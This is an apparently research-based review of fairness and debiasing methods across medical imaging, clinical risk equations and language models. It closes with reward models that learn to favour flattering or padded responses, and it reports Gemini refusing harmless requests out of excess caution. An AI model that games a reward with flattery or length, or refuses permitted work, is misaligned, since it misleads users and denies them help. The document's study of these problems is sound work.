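Jones and colleagues distinguish the patient's actual condition from the recorded label Y, because doctors and labelling software make mistakes. They divide an image into D, the features that the disease causes, and G, the features that reveal the patient's group. They call a dataset unbiased if G doesn't help predict Y once D is known (Y ⊥ G | D). Groups can differ in three ways that break this condition, and each difference can be legitimate or unfair.

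| What differs between groups | Legitimate example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: how common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease looks in each racial group |
| Presentation: how the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later, when the disease is more advanced |
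| Annotation: how people or software label it | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases | Software that extracts labels from radiology reports makes more mistakes in some languages |

The data alone cannot show whether a difference is legitimate. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would persist where the model will be used, whether a known biological mechanism explains it, and whether a medical ethicist would accept the model using it.

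If the difference is legitimate, they recommend ordinary training, sometimes with the patient's age or sex as an input, since doctors use such information too. Hiding the attribute makes most sense for an unfair difference in prevalence, where resampling is another option. For an unfair difference in presentation, they knew of no general remedy except better data. For unfair labels, they suggest relabelling everyone by the same rules.

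### Why hiding an attribute cannot help on familiar data

Fair representation learning is a group of invariance penalties that try to remove all information about the protected attribute from a network's internal representation. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that it cannot improve predictions if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. They call the method effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. They call it harmless if the representation still contains everything in the image that helps predict the label in the test data. The proof shows that it cannot be both:

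1. A representation without group information can depend only on D.
2. Ordinary training keeps what helps predict the label and discards the rest. It therefore keeps group information only if G helps once D is known.
3. The method can be effective only if G helps in the training data.
4. A representation that depends only on D is harmless only if G does not help in the test data.
5. If the two distributions are the same, G cannot help in one and be useless in the other.

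The first step has a gap, because a network can combine D and G so that the traces of the group cancel out, as Makar and D'Amour's X-ray model did when it used sex in the opposite direction. But the conclusion doesn't need that step. If a representation contains everything that helps predict the label, it determines the best possible prediction. If it also contains no group information, the best prediction contains none either, so a model trained in the ordinary way would not need to keep any in its representation.

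Suppose that among patients with a faint shadow on a scan, 30% of those over 60 and 10% of younger patients have the disease, and that the two age groups are the same size. A model that uses age predicts 30% and 10%, with a mean squared error of 0.15. A model that ignores age predicts 20% for everyone, with an error of 0.16. Now suppose the age difference came from faulty records, and the true risk at the clinic using the model is 20% in both groups. The model that ignores age still has an error of 0.16, but the one that uses age has an error of 0.17. Hiding age therefore reduces the error only if the age difference is absent where the model is used.

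The second step assumes enough training data. With too little, ordinary training may pick up useless group information, and a penalty might help by removing it. The proof also covers only predictive performance. A developer who wants equal rates of positive predictions as a goal in itself may accept the loss in performance.

### What happened across medical images

Jones and colleagues tested these ideas on five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. They did 660 training runs across 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, where the attribute was sex, age, race or skin type. When training and test data came from the same unaltered collection, hiding the attribute lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all 11 combinations.

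They then damaged the training data for half of the diseased patients in one group and tested on unaltered data. In separate experiments, they blurred these patients' images, removed the patients, or labelled them healthy. Hiding the attribute raised the disadvantaged group's accuracy only when the images were blurry and the group was easy to recognise from them. It helped little when patients were missing or mislabelled. Where the group was hard to recognise, hiding the attribute substantially lowered accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the network could not separate faint traces of the group from signs of disease.

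*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) lists how well a classifier can recognise each attribute in these images.

| Images | Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | Sex | 0.64 |
| Skin images | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin images | Age | 0.80 |
| Retinal photographs | Age | 0.81 |
| Skin images | Skin type | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.92–0.93 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | 0.94–0.95 |
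| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.98–0.99 |

Deleting the race column therefore does little to stop a model from inferring race from X-rays. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that models could usually recognise race almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole image.

*No Fair Lunch* favoured hiding the attribute for unfair differences in prevalence and was doubtful about doing so for differences in presentation. In the experiments, however, hiding it helped with presentation and did little for prevalence. Artificial blur is much simpler than a disease that doctors see at a later stage, so this result may not carry over to late referral.

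Wrong labels in one group seem like a good reason to hide the attribute. Jones and Glocker labelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group healthy. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the group was hard to recognise (AUC below 0.9), because both groups had to share one rule and most labels were correct, but when the group was easy to recognise, the model could learn a separate rule for it, including the labelling mistakes.

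In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) got better results by keeping the group information. Segmentation models draw the outline of an object. In one experiment, they shrank the training outlines for half of the women in a set of celebrity portraits and left the men's unchanged. During training, their model used each person's sex to learn how the two outlining styles differed. Afterwards, it treated everyone as male, so it applied the more accurate style of the men's outlines to all portraits.

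Ordinary training left a gap of 5.5 points between men and women in the overlap between predicted and correct outlines, measured as a percentage of the area the two cover together. Penalties that suppress group information left a gap of 5.5 to 6.7 points, and the new method left 0.5. When the team shrank the outlines for all the women, the gap was 21.0 points with ordinary training and 8.9 with the new method.

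The advantage was smaller or absent on other data. On skin lesions, suppressing group information reduced the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 points to between 13.0 and 13.9, but average overlap fell. The new method reduced the gap to 6.7 points and raised average overlap. On images of cells, a demographic parity penalty did about as well as the new method. The new method also needs one group with better outlines to serve as the standard for the others. If every group has poor outlines, the method will reproduce their errors.

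### Losing accuracy by removing a redundant feature

Jones and colleagues' proof covers features that add information about the label. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, had already shown that removing a feature can be harmful even if it adds no such information. They studied overparameterised linear regression, in which the model has more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and standard training tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squares. Removing a feature changes which set of weights training finds.

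Suppose two measurements, z₁ and z₂, fully determine the target y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. A spurious feature s = z₁ + z₂ is also available, but it adds no information to them. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2.

- Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2. It gives z₂ a weight of 0, because the example reveals nothing about z₂.
- With s, the model can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. The sum of squares is then 2 instead of 4, so training prefers this solution. Its prediction is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + z₂.

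For a new case with z₁ = z₂ = 1, the correct answer is 4. The model with s predicts 3 and the model without it predicts 2, so removing s doubles the error. If s were z₁ − z₂ instead, the model with s would predict 1, and removing s would reduce the error.

With a third measurement, groups can fare differently. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and let the training example again have z₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. The model with s predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the model without it predicts 2z₁. The model with s gets the z₂ term exactly right but gives the z₃ term the wrong sign, so removing s harms people who differ mainly in z₂ and helps people who differ mainly in z₃.

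Removing an attribute can hurt even when the data are balanced. Khani and Liang prove that, with at least four measurements, the same values of the attribute and the label are compatible with data where removing the attribute helps and data where it hurts. This is true even if the attribute and the label are unrelated in both training and test data. A developer who checks only the correlation between the two therefore cannot predict the effect of removing the attribute.

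They also trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA portraits to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature, whether the person was wearing earrings, was in a separate column, so removing that column left the earrings visible in the photographs.

| Group | Share of test images | Accuracy with the column | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
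| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, but worst-group accuracy rose by almost 26 points, so a developer who cares most about the worst-off group would remove the column. In a toxic comment classifier, replacing identity words with a neutral token raised accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" by 19 points but lowered it on toxic comments containing the word by 40 points. Khani and Liang noticed that some comments are toxic only because of the identity they mention, so replacing the word sometimes removed evidence of toxicity.

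The loss from overparameterisation is avoidable. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, it shrank as the training set grew. Khani and Liang also used the model with the spurious feature to label 50,000 more examples, then trained a second model, without the feature, on those examples. On CelebA, the second model recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the gain for people with earrings only.

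### Cancer risk with and without race

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of leaving race out of a clinical model. Among 4,230 patients in southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer, the cancer returned within three years in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of White patients. The table compares a model without race to one that includes it, assuming doctors closely monitor everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%.

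| Group | Missed recurrences, without race | Missed recurrences, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Adding race would catch about ten more recurrences among the three minority groups and miss about ten more among White patients, given each group's size and recurrence rate. The overall share of missed recurrences barely changes (7.2% without race, 7.3% with it).

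Khor and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that including race improved predictions for minority patients. For Black patients, including race made the predicted risks more realistic but lowered AUC from 0.79 to 0.76. Net benefit, a score that weighs detected recurrences against unnecessary monitoring, also fell slightly for Black and White patients and rose for the other two groups. The numbers are small, and the confidence intervals for missed recurrences among Black patients overlap almost completely.

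*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Including race in risk prediction identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced breast cancer, but fewer of the White and Asian women who would.

Race can also improve a prediction by indicating how reliable the other data are. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69.1% of them Black. Colorectal cancer was more common among the Black participants, but fewer of them reported a family history of it (5.9%, compared with 8.4% of White participants), and more said they didn't know. A recorded "no" was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for Black participants.

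A model without race had to give family history the same weight for everyone, multiplying the predicted odds of cancer by 1.26. The model with race multiplied them by 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants, and it also gave Black participants without a reported family history a higher starting risk. When each model selected the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, Black participants made up 66.1% of those selected by the model without race and 74.4% of those selected by the model with race. Because the number of places was fixed, the model with race selected fewer White participants. Adding race raised the overall AUC only from 0.606 to 0.613, so it changed who would be screened much more than it improved the ranking.

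### Kidney and lung equations

More and more institutions and specialties in medicine are giving up tools that take race into account, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The best-known case is kidney function, which doctors estimate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For two decades, the standard equations raised the estimate for Black patients.

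Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, explain that the equation published in 1999 added 21% to Black patients' estimated kidney function, on the theory that Black people have more muscle on average. They call this theory a misconception without evidence. A later version of the equation added 16%. US patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20, so a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have scored 20.9 under the later version and could not yet have started accumulating time.

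The US transplant network banned the race adjustment in 2022 and then required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. According to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*, a national study by Khazanchi and colleagues found that 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025. Hooper Lundy's *Corrections to Race-Based Kidney Function Estimates* (2026) reports that transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings without reducing access for other groups. But at the Chicago hospital that Obayemi and colleagues studied, only 109 of 274 eligible patients got time back, and 104 had no suitable laboratory records.

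Doctors reduce or withhold some cancer drugs when kidney function is poor, so a lower estimate can also deprive a patient of treatment. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes a simulation with 340 Black patients in early drug trials. Dropping the race term from the older equation increased the number who would be ineligible or get an adjusted dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The current equation, which researchers refitted after removing race, has a smaller effect. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) found little effect for diabetes drugs in a study of 300 Black patients.

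Lung tests compare a patient's results with those of healthy people of the same age, height, sex and, until recently, race. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, Russell, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the newly recommended equations to 7,877 patients at an Atlanta hospital, 89% of whom were Black. The table shows how many results counted as abnormal before and after the change.

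| Measurement | Black patients | White patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air breathed out in one second | 37.4% → 52.1% | 48.0% → 38.0% | 29.0% → 20.7% |
| Total air breathed out | 32.4% → 48.4% | 38.0% → 26.1% | 26.1% → 18.2% |
| Total lung capacity | 6.7% → 40.8% | 12.7% → 17.8% | 12.4% → 16.8% |

For the two measurements of exhaled air, the new equation is a weighted average of the old race-specific ones. For total lung capacity, the recommended equation is based only on White populations, so it compares every patient with White people even though it doesn't use the patient's race. Comparison with the old method also exaggerates the change, because that method included a 12% correction for Black patients, and its standard for men dated from 1964 and included many smokers.

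Whether the additional abnormal results are correct depends on what happens to the patients later. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) followed patients at one hospital. Black patients whose results became abnormal under the new equation for exhaled air had a lung function trajectory similar to that of Black patients whose results were abnormal under both equations. White patients whose results became normal resembled those whose results were normal under both. This suggests the race adjustment had hidden real disease, at least at that hospital. An abnormal result can get a patient specialist care, but it can also rule out surgery or a job.

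### The case against using race

Race is a crude substitute for biology or circumstances. One adjustment for "Black" covers both patients with recent roots in Africa or the Caribbean and patients whose families have lived in the United States for generations. The Atlanta study included both groups, and a technician sometimes assigned the patient's race. More direct measurements can reduce the need for a race adjustment. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, to the kidney equation had already cut the adjustment from 16% to 8% before the switch to race-free equations.

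An adjustment can also make the effects of past neglect look normal. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) cites evidence that Black people have 12% to 15% lower lung function than White people of the same age, sex and height. If polluted air or poor care causes part of that difference, a race-specific standard classifies damaged lungs as healthy. If doctors have diagnosed a disease less often in one group, a model that uses race can learn that the group needs less care. Zink and colleagues mention such biased labels as a reason race adjustment may fail elsewhere.

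The law can prohibit the use of race even when it improves accuracy. US lenders may not use race in credit decisions, however well it predicts repayment. In medicine, a proposed class action claims that the organ-sharing network prolonged Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the race adjustment in kidney scores. The network replies that its policy did not specify how to calculate the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

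Some of this dispute is about facts. Researchers can test whether including race improves a model's predictions for new patients in each group, whether a difference persists at another hospital, and whether a direct measurement makes race unnecessary. Larger studies could settle whether Khor and colleagues' model misses fewer recurrences in Black patients.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Measuring accuracy cannot settle whether catching ten recurrences in minority patients justifies missing ten in White patients, or how many unnecessary tests one early diagnosis is worth. People also disagree about whether a doctor may treat two patients with otherwise identical records differently because of race. Choosing a lung standard also involves a value judgement, because "normal" can mean typical of a group or free of avoidable damage.

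Both sides can support better records. If clinics asked every patient about family history with equal care, and patients had equal access to their relatives' diagnoses, a cancer model would no longer need race to correct for missing answers.

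## What goes wrong when these methods are used on language models?

A language model learns from large amounts of text to classify or produce language. Developers use such models to flag abusive posts, answer questions and give advice, and they try to remove bias with the same families of methods described above. Biased labels are a greater difficulty here than in medicine, where a later test can often confirm whether a patient had a disease. People judge whether a post is offensive or an answer is helpful, so the labels may contain the bias that the developer wants to remove.

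### Borrowed methods and toxic tweets

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) applied debiasing methods to toxicity detection after they had worked on tasks such as detecting contradictions between sentences. The study used 86,000 tweets, of which annotators had labelled 32,000 toxic without seeing the author's profile or the conversation. Swear words, identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", and features of African American English (AAE) all predicted the toxic label. AAE is common among African Americans, so a method that treats it as a spurious feature is also dealing with a proxy for race.

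One method, Learned-Mixin, trains two models together. The input to a simple model is only the suspected cue, such as the number of swear words or the probability that the tweet is in AAE, while the input to a large model is the whole tweet. Training scores their combined prediction, which improves little if the large model also learns to use the cue. The developer then uses the large model alone.

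The other methods don't require anyone to name the cue. AFLite repeatedly fits simple classifiers to parts of the data and discards the examples they predict most easily, on the theory that easy examples contain shortcuts. DataMaps records how confident a model is in each example's label during training, and how much that confidence varies, then sorts the examples into easy, ambiguous and hard. Zhou and colleagues used each method to select a third of the training data to keep. The last three columns below show how often each model flagged a given kind of harmless tweet.

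| Training | Accuracy | Identity terms | Swear words | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% |
| Random third of the data | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% |
| Learned-Mixin, word lists | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% | – |
| Learned-Mixin, dialect | – | – | – | 16.1% |
| AFLite | 93.9% | 11.3% | 68.0% | 16.8% |
| DataMaps, hard examples | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% |

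Learned-Mixin reduced false alarms on swearing by 20 points but lost almost four points of accuracy and did nothing for identity terms. Training on hard examples helped with identity terms and, a little, with dialect. It didn't help with race, however. On 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their own race, the ordinary model flagged 12.6% of those by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a gap of 5.4 points. With hard examples the gap was 5.3. AFLite, which hadn't reduced false alarms on AAE at all, brought it down to 4.3. (These comparisons assume that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.)

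Zhou and colleagues then changed the labels instead. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in the English more common among white Americans. They relabelled a tweet as harmless if annotators had called it toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets originally labelled toxic. An ordinary model trained on the new labels flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, and the racial gap fell to 3.7 points. Both results were better than any borrowed method achieved.

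Relabelling probably worked better because the other methods treat the labels as correct. Suppose annotators call 20 of 100 harmless greetings in AAE toxic, but only 2 of 100 in other dialects. A model that classifies all 200 greetings as harmless is right every time, but training counts 22 of its answers as mistakes. Knowing the dialect doesn't reduce that count, but it lets the model lower its loss by giving greetings in AAE a 20% chance of being toxic and the others a 2% chance. Any trace of dialect can lower the loss in this way, so if one is removed, training still favours using another. The methods were developed for tasks where the misleading cues were mostly accidents of how people had written the examples, whereas the cues in the tweets reflected how people judge certain speakers.

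The researchers agreed with 84% of the new labels in a sample of 50, and they warn against using GPT-3 translations in real applications. The remedy also depends on the rewritten tweet keeping its meaning, so it can't correct labels for identity terms, because replacing "gay" with "straight" changes what the tweet says.

### Questions where equal treatment is the wrong answer

A toxicity classifier should usually treat a greeting the same way in any dialect. Many tests of language models apply this rule to every question, changing the group mentioned and counting any change in the answer as bias. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and found that a model blind to group differences could score perfectly on 32 of them.

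One of their own questions concerns a clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. Which headpiece might the store refuse to let a job applicant wear: a baseball cap, a hijab, or neither, because neither requires accommodation? Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a US employer must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The store may therefore enforce its rule against the cap but generally has to make an exception for the hijab. An answer that treats the two alike is legally wrong, and a store that followed it could turn away Muslim women who wear a hijab. If a developer removed every sign of religion from the question, nobody could answer it, because the two headpieces could no longer be told apart.

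Wang and colleagues divide fairness questions into three kinds. Descriptive questions have a factual answer, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Normative questions depend on a value, such as whether an employer should make a special effort to recruit one group. Correlation questions, such as asking a model to complete "The woman worked as", leave it unclear whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be. They consider correlation questions too vague to test whether a model draws the right distinctions, so they wrote none.

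Their benchmark has eight scenarios with 2,000 questions each. The descriptive scenarios cover religious populations, occupations, law and asylum. The normative ones cover harmful assumptions, harmful phrases, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. In each scenario, half of the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them equally. The set is less varied than 16,000 distinct questions would be, because the legal ones rephrase 66 situations for each half.

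Two scores summarise the answers. DiffAware is the share of distinction questions on which the model picks the right group. CtxtAware is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of equal-treatment questions on which the model wrongly picks a group. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 distinction questions and wrongly picks a group in 300 of 1,000 equal-treatment questions. Its DiffAware is 600/1,000 = 0.60 and its CtxtAware is 600/(600 + 300) = 0.67. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, gets a DiffAware of 1.00 and a CtxtAware of 0.50. A model that guesses at random gets a third on both.

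Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on older fairness benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

The researchers then added four standard debiasing instructions to the prompts of three larger models. One was to answer as if the model had never seen any protected characteristic. The instructions lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, most of all on normative questions. They also made models abandon correct facts. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged distinctions raised DiffAware on normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware. No single instruction specified when a distinction was appropriate.

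Some of the answers scored as correct are open to dispute. The affirmative action questions assume that such programmes are necessary to correct past discrimination, so a model can lose points by reflecting a different view. In these questions, the cases that call for a distinction use well-paid occupations where a minority is underrepresented, while the cases that call for equal treatment use poorly paid ones where neither group is underrepresented. A model could therefore do well by judging how well a job pays, without knowing whether any group is underrepresented in it.

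### Do models lack awareness, or default to a simple rule?

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation for the low scores. They think models can often recognise relevant differences but, when they have to answer in one step, substitute the easier rule of treating everyone alike. They call this fairness heuristic substitution, after the psychological finding that people replace a hard question with an easier one.

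Zhang and colleagues first gave the model definitions of two principles, "liberty" (equal treatment) and "difference", and asked it which applied. The model then answered the original question with its choice in context. They tested this two-stage method on the four normative scenarios with ten models, including recent ones like GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6. It had the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and scenario, even though one competing method gave the models a solved example of each kind.

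DiffAware leaves out the equal-treatment questions, though. The table averages the ten models' results and adds accuracy on all the questions.

| Scenario | DiffAware, direct answer | DiffAware, two stages | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33.0% | 52.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Harmful phrases | 24.1% | 53.2% | 60.0% | 71.9% |
| Affirmative action | 56.8% | 85.0% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
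| Cultural appropriation | 42.9% | 54.3% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

In the first two scenarios, the models improved overall. On affirmative action, they gained 28 points on the distinction questions and lost as many on the others. This is because eight of the ten models chose "difference" in the first stage for more than 96% of the affirmative action questions, although it was right for only half. Their accuracy was between 50% and 55%. When the researchers supplied the correct principle, all ten models scored between 63% and 90%. The models could therefore apply the correct principle when given it, but mostly failed to identify it themselves. The higher scores need some caution, because telling a model that equal treatment applies practically gives it the answer.

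The direct answers fit the substitution theory in one scenario and contradict it in another. On harmful phrases, Qwen2.5-7B got nearly every equal-treatment question right but only 8% of the distinction questions, as we would expect from a model that treats everyone alike. On harmful assumptions, four of the ten models got none of the 1,000 equal-treatment questions right, whereas a model that treats everyone alike would have got nearly all of them right.

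Zhang and colleagues also compared the activity of individual units in seven of the models when the prompt contained the correct principle and when it contained the opposite one, and identified the units that changed most. Switching off 100 of these units per layer lowered scores by 14 points on distinction questions and 20 on equal-treatment questions, compared with about one point or less for random units. When models answered directly, the units linked to equal treatment were usually the more active. This is evidence that the units affect the answers, but the two prompts differed by only one word, so some units may respond to that word rather than to a principle of fairness.

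Several experiments could help decide between the accounts. A neutral first question, without definitions that invite the answer "difference", would show whether models can tell the two kinds of case apart. If an irrelevant first question raised scores just as much, the extra step itself would explain the gain. There is already some reason to suspect this, since in the two harm scenarios it made little difference whether the researchers supplied the correct principle or the opposite one. Separate factual questions could show whether a model knows who is underrepresented in an occupation before it is asked what to do about it.

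Any such experiment would need many different prompts, because the wording can affect whether a model appears to largely ignore group differences or to be highly sensitive to them. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B's DiffAware on affirmative action ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 combinations of prompt wording.

### Google's image generator

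In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Wang and colleagues open their paper with this episode. Google stopped the system from generating images of people and published an explanation on 23 February. It had tuned the system to show a range of people because it has users around the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want players of only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google also said the model had become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

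Varying ethnicity makes sense when the request leaves it open. When a user asks for a white veterinarian or for German soldiers in 1943, ethnicity is part of the request, so varying it makes the picture wrong. Google chose the right attribute to adjust but didn't account for requests that already specify or imply it. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues found a similar mistake in text. When they asked Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China and told it to avoid stereotypes, its list began with Benedict Cumberbatch.

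### Erasing a concept from a model's representation

A developer can try to delete an attribute from a model's internal representation instead of instructing the model to ignore it. A common technique is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation, then remove whatever information the probe used, and repeat until no probe can predict the attribute. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the probe may also use information about the task, even when the attribute's own features are enough to predict the attribute perfectly. The method then removes that task information too.

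Suppose a model represents each person with two numbers, the first for occupation (positive for nurses, negative for engineers) and the second for sex (positive for women, negative for men). A classifier uses only the first number, so it is already fair in this respect, but the developer erases sex to be safe.

| Person | Share of data | Original | After one round of erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
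| Female nurse | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| Male engineer | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| Female engineer | 10% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1.6, 1.6) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1.6, −1.6) |

The second number alone identifies everyone's sex. But Kumar and colleagues analyse probes that maximise the margin between the two classes, and using the sum of the two numbers gives a wider margin. The sum is 2 for every woman and −2 for every man, so each person is 1.41 units from the boundary. With the second number alone, the closest people are only 1 unit away. The probe therefore uses the sum, and erasure subtracts half of it from each number.

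Now 80% of people are at (0, 0), and the model can't distinguish the nurses from the engineers among them. The classifier has also become unfair. A new female nurse at (1, 3) moves to (−1, 1) and is classified as an engineer, while a male nurse at (1, −3) moves to (2, −2) and is still classified as a nurse. Another round of erasure would move all four kinds of people in the table to (0, 0).

Kumar and colleagues found the same collapse. They started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so successful erasure should have changed nothing. On the MNLI sentence pairs, where the concept was negation, repeated erasure reduced accuracy to the level of guessing whenever concept and label were correlated. On two collections of tweets, where the concept was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because in an artificial dataset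 the classifier relied on the concept more after a few rounds of erasure than at the start.

They also tested adversarial training, which did not significantly reduce reliance on gender or race in the tweets. On MNLI, it made a clean classifier start using the unwanted concept.

Newer methods choose more carefully what to remove. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept and changes the representation as little as possible. In the example, it uses averages over the whole dataset instead of the few people closest to the boundary. In the last column of the table, every nurse still has a positive first number and every engineer a negative one, but the averages for women and men are now identical. The method in the 2025 paper is designed to keep more of the task information under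 the same guarantee.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that more flexible classifiers can still recover the concept. In the last column, female nurses are at 0.4 and male nurses at 1.6, so anyone who knows a person's occupation can tell their sex from this value. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests for this by training a separate probe within each task class, and reports that a low score on the ordinary linear test doesn't generally mean a low score on this stricter one.

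When sex and occupation are correlated, no algorithm can erase all information about sex without also erasing some information about occupation. In the example, 80% of nurses are women and 80% of engineers are men, so anyone who can tell occupation from a representation can guess sex correctly 80% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the conditions the data must meet for perfect erasure to be possible.

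### Length and flattery in reward models

Chatbot developers face a similar choice when they train a model to give responses that people like. They show annotators pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict which one annotators prefer, and use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If annotators tend to prefer long or flattering responses, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery even when they don't make a response better.

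*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses invariance penalties to prevent this. To correct for length, the method groups responses by length and penalises differences in reward distribution between the groups. The unconditional version compares all responses, like demographic parity, while the conditional version compares preferred responses only with preferred ones and rejected only with rejected, like equalized odds. As with other classifiers, the right penalty depends on how the cue and the label came to be related.

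The flattery experiment used a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. After ordinary training, the model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test questions. The unconditional penalty cut that to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. But in every question, the user had suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, but not that it would stop the model from agreeing with users who are wrong, which is the usual worry about flattery.

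The better penalty varied from task to task. In tests of classifying reviews as positive or negative, the conditional penalty raised average accuracy on Yelp reviews from about 70% to 98%. On IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy from 74% to about 59%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%.

Length is a harder case than a fixed phrase because a response may be long for a good reason. Suppose 60% of long responses and 30% of short ones are good, and an accurate reward model gives 1 to good responses and 0 to bad ones. Long responses then earn 0.6 on average and short ones 0.3. The unconditional penalty applies to this difference even though every reward is correct, so the reward model can avoid the penalty only by scoring good long responses too low or bad short ones too high.

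The conditional penalty leaves the accurate model unchanged, but it can also leave the annotators' bias in place because, as with the tweets, the method treats the labels as correct. Suppose annotators approve every good response plus half of the bad long ones. A reward model that copies them exactly gives 1 to every approved response and 0 to every rejected one. Rewards then don't vary with length within either group, so the penalty is zero and the chatbot still learns to pad its answers.

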